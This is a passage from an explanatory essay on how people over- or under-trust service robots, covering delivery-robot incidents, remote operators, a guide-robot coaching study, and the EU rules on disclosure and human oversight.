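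People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved to avoid them. Some robots sounded a car horn, and others used a polite female voice to ask people to let them past. At the busier site, near-collisions were frequent because pedestrians walked fast and seldom looked down, and the robots were only about knee-high. At the quieter site, people stopped to watch, and some opened the food compartments of parked robots while waiting for their own meals.

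Because people moved out of the way, they had little chance to learn whether the robots could avoid them. Someone who has often seen a robot pass smoothly through a crowd may conclude that it steers around people, even though they made way for it.

Remote operators can hide a robot's limits in the same way. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the Korean delivery service Baemin's robots covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention after two years of commercial operation in Seoul. The other 0.8% is eight metres in every kilometre, about the width of a small road, so a robot could reach 99.2% and still need a person at one crossing in every kilometre. Rojas writes that interventions tend to cluster at crossings, building works and sudden obstacles.

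Operators' figures are hard to compare. Serve Robotics, an American delivery company, estimated in a document reproduced in *CostNav* (2025) that its robots could navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously. That percentage is a share of places, not of distance travelled, so it doesn't show that Baemin's robots are better.

Delivery robots in Seoul now need about an eighth as many interventions per delivery as they did originally, and one operator supervises more than 20 robots instead of two or three. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, an operator handles roughly the same number of interventions, so the work isn't necessarily more boring. But those interventions are spread across about eight times as many robots, so the operator probably knows less about each robot's surroundings when taking over.

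Suppose a robot crosses a busy junction by itself 80% of the time, and an operator rescues it in 90% of the remaining cases. People at the junction see it succeed 98% of the time. They are right to expect the service to work, but they overestimate what the robot can do alone. The difference will matter if the connection drops or the operator is busy. A light that came on whenever the operator was driving would let regular users learn which parts of the route the robot can't manage.

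Bystanders can help too. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot, and one walked beside it with their arms around it after it started moving again. These videos can't show how often people help, because people are unlikely to post videos of pedestrians walking past a stuck robot.

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were injured (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). Starship Technologies, the robot's operator, said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). A robot that mistakes a red light for a green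 one does not detect a problem, so the mistake would not prompt it to call an operator.

The bus driver therefore had to supervise the robot. The city's transport company said the driver had noticed the robot approaching, but it is not known whether the driver expected it to stop. The transport company said the robot then left the scene, while Starship said it was moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

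### When a fleet changes overnight

A software update can make people's expectations of a robot out of date. Serve Robotics has replaced its hand-written navigation rules with a single learned model. Rojas reports that the company said in December 2026 that early use had cut supervisors' interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. A robot that used to take three seconds to reach a pedestrian would then take two, leaving less time for someone used to stepping aside at the last moment.

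Nurses may keep helping a robot cabinet at lifts after an update has made their help unnecessary. A one-line notice ("Since Monday, the robot boards most lifts by itself") could help them stop sooner, provided someone had measured how often the updated robot does so in that hospital.

Robots that share a central system can also fail at the same time. In Chicago in 2026, several delivery robots run by the company Coco crowded a pavement as they left their station. Coco said a "deployment error" had rerouted them all at once (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Having one operator for every 20 robots works only if the robots rarely need help at the same time, and a shared fault can make many of them need it at once.

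### A collision in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood, California, and filmed a Serve delivery robot repeatedly moving into his path. When he sped up to get around it, the robot stopped and his scooter hit it, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

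Serve accepted that its robot had blocked Chaney's way, and said the cause was a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them. Serve also said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely during the collision, according to Rojas. The company described the robot as coming to a full stop, its "fail-safe state" when it senses a pedestrian close by, but Chaney said it then backed into him, according to Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*.

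Chaney probably misjudged the robot's next movement, since he presumably wouldn't have accelerated if he had expected to hit it. Some online commenters accused him of hitting it on purpose for money, but he denied wanting to sue, and Serve's explanation doesn't depend on his motives.

It is much harder to say whether he overtrusted the robot. He may have expected it to give way eventually, as Serve Robotics says its robots are designed to do, including for people who use mobility aids. That would be overtrust, and the company's description would support it. But he had just seen the robot block him several times, so he may have hurried past because he didn't trust it at all. The film would look the same in either case. He said afterwards that the robot's movements "seemed really intentional", but that is a view about its motives, not its reliability. To settle the question, someone would have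 had to ask him what he expected just before he pulled out.

The collision also shows that a robot's stop can be safe for someone in front of it but dangerous for someone right behind it. Chaney had received no leaflet or briefing and couldn't have consulted one while steering. A brake light would have been more useful to him, though it might still have come on too late.

### A guide the user cannot see

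Sighted pedestrians can watch a robot, but a blind person following a robot guide dog has to judge it by the pull of the lead, sound and touch, often while walking towards something the robot has detected and she hasn't.

In *CANINE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a system that coaches people to go through a doorway with such a robot. They first interviewed an expert coach and a visually impaired user. Learners often understood the robot's signal but failed to make the right movement, and doors were the hardest part. A clear statement from a robot may therefore be little use to someone who hasn't practised how to respond.

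The system divides the task into reaching the door, opening it and entering the room. It estimates a learner's proficiency at each part as

(novice's time − learner's time)/(novice's time − expert's time),

limited to between 0 and 1. If a novice takes 60 seconds to open the door, an expert takes 20, and the learner takes 50, her proficiency is 0.25. In practice, the software updates its estimate of her time after each attempt, because one slow attempt may be bad luck. She then practises whichever part has the lowest score.

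A camera on the user's chest records each attempt. One AI model describes her movements, and another determines whether she stood in the wrong place or misunderstood the robot's signal. The system gives advice only after the attempt, so that it doesn't distract her near a moving door.

Blindfolded volunteers learned faster with this coaching than with general spoken instructions, and performed better at the end. Their improvement lasted at least two weeks. However, only one visually impaired person took part in the final case study, and blindfolded people lack the experience of getting around without sight that many blind people have.

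The coaching also treats the robot's behaviour as fixed and teaches the person to follow it well, but not when to stop following it. In the evacuation experiments, people who could see safe exits still followed a robot towards danger, and a blind user has fewer ways to discover such a mistake. A robot could help by describing something she can check, such as "There's a closed door in front of you, with the handle on the left". If she reaches out and finds no handle, she knows to stop.

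### Robots at home

Pagliarani and colleagues name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies developing robots for homes and workplaces. When 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in 2025, it said that owners could book a company employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it didn't know. The same robot may therefore fold towels under a person's control one day and under its software's control the next. An owner who remembers the neat towels but not who controlled the robot will expect too much of the software, and a guest may not know that remote control is possible.

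The robot could announce each change of control, but companies may be tempted to make such announcements discreet. Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026), in *From Rights to Rites*, interviewed 33 people who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Company policy required announcements about recording, and one interviewee described softening them to avoid interrupting conversations. A common approach was to use a small permanent cue and give a full explanation only on request. Householders would probably prefer this to constant speech. But some participants in the teaching experiment misread the robot's gaze, which suggests that people can miss a subtle cue. The interviews also concerned voice assistants and similar devices, not robots that handle objects and can drop them.

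### What European law requires

Two European laws and an international standard deal most directly with what makers must disclose and what supervisors must be able to do.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover service robots? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not directly, if the robot counts as machinery |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | Yes, if the robot counts as machinery |
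| ISO 13482 | Voluntary standard | The 2014 edition covers personal care robots |

Article 13 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to give the organisations that use them instructions covering the system's capabilities, limits, accuracy and arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on machines too much. The experiments with drivers suggest that explaining a system's specific limits will do more good than reminding people of this bias.

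These duties won't apply directly to most service robots. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, points out that this should spare manufacturers from assessing the same machine under both laws. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for a list of sensitive uses and by 12 months for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

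The new requirements won't cover all the AI in a robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, narrows the meaning of "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes AI meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. Software that stops the cabinet before it hits a patient would count as a safety component. A language model that chats to nurses probably wouldn't, even if it wrongly told them that the robot could manage the lift and they left urgent samples with the robot.

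The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to let a supervisor receive information remotely, stop and restart the machine, and move it to a safe position. The information must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention. The Tallinn robot's undetected mistake shows how hard it could be to provide such alerts. Makers must also describe in the instructions any risks that remain after they have made the design as safe as they can.

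ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots that fetch things or give information. The 2014 edition excludes medical devices, and pavement delivery robots don't fit its categories well. A revision has been drafted to cover service robots in general. Makers can use such standards to help show that a robot is safe, but a certificate for the robot's design doesn't show that the people around it know what it can't do.

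The instructions these laws require go to the buyer. A hospital can pass them on to its nurses. Under the Omnibus, organisations are still expected to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they no longer have a duty to ensure a sufficient level of it. Hospital visitors and pedestrians will rarely see any instructions, so they can learn about a robot's limits only from the robot or nearby signs.
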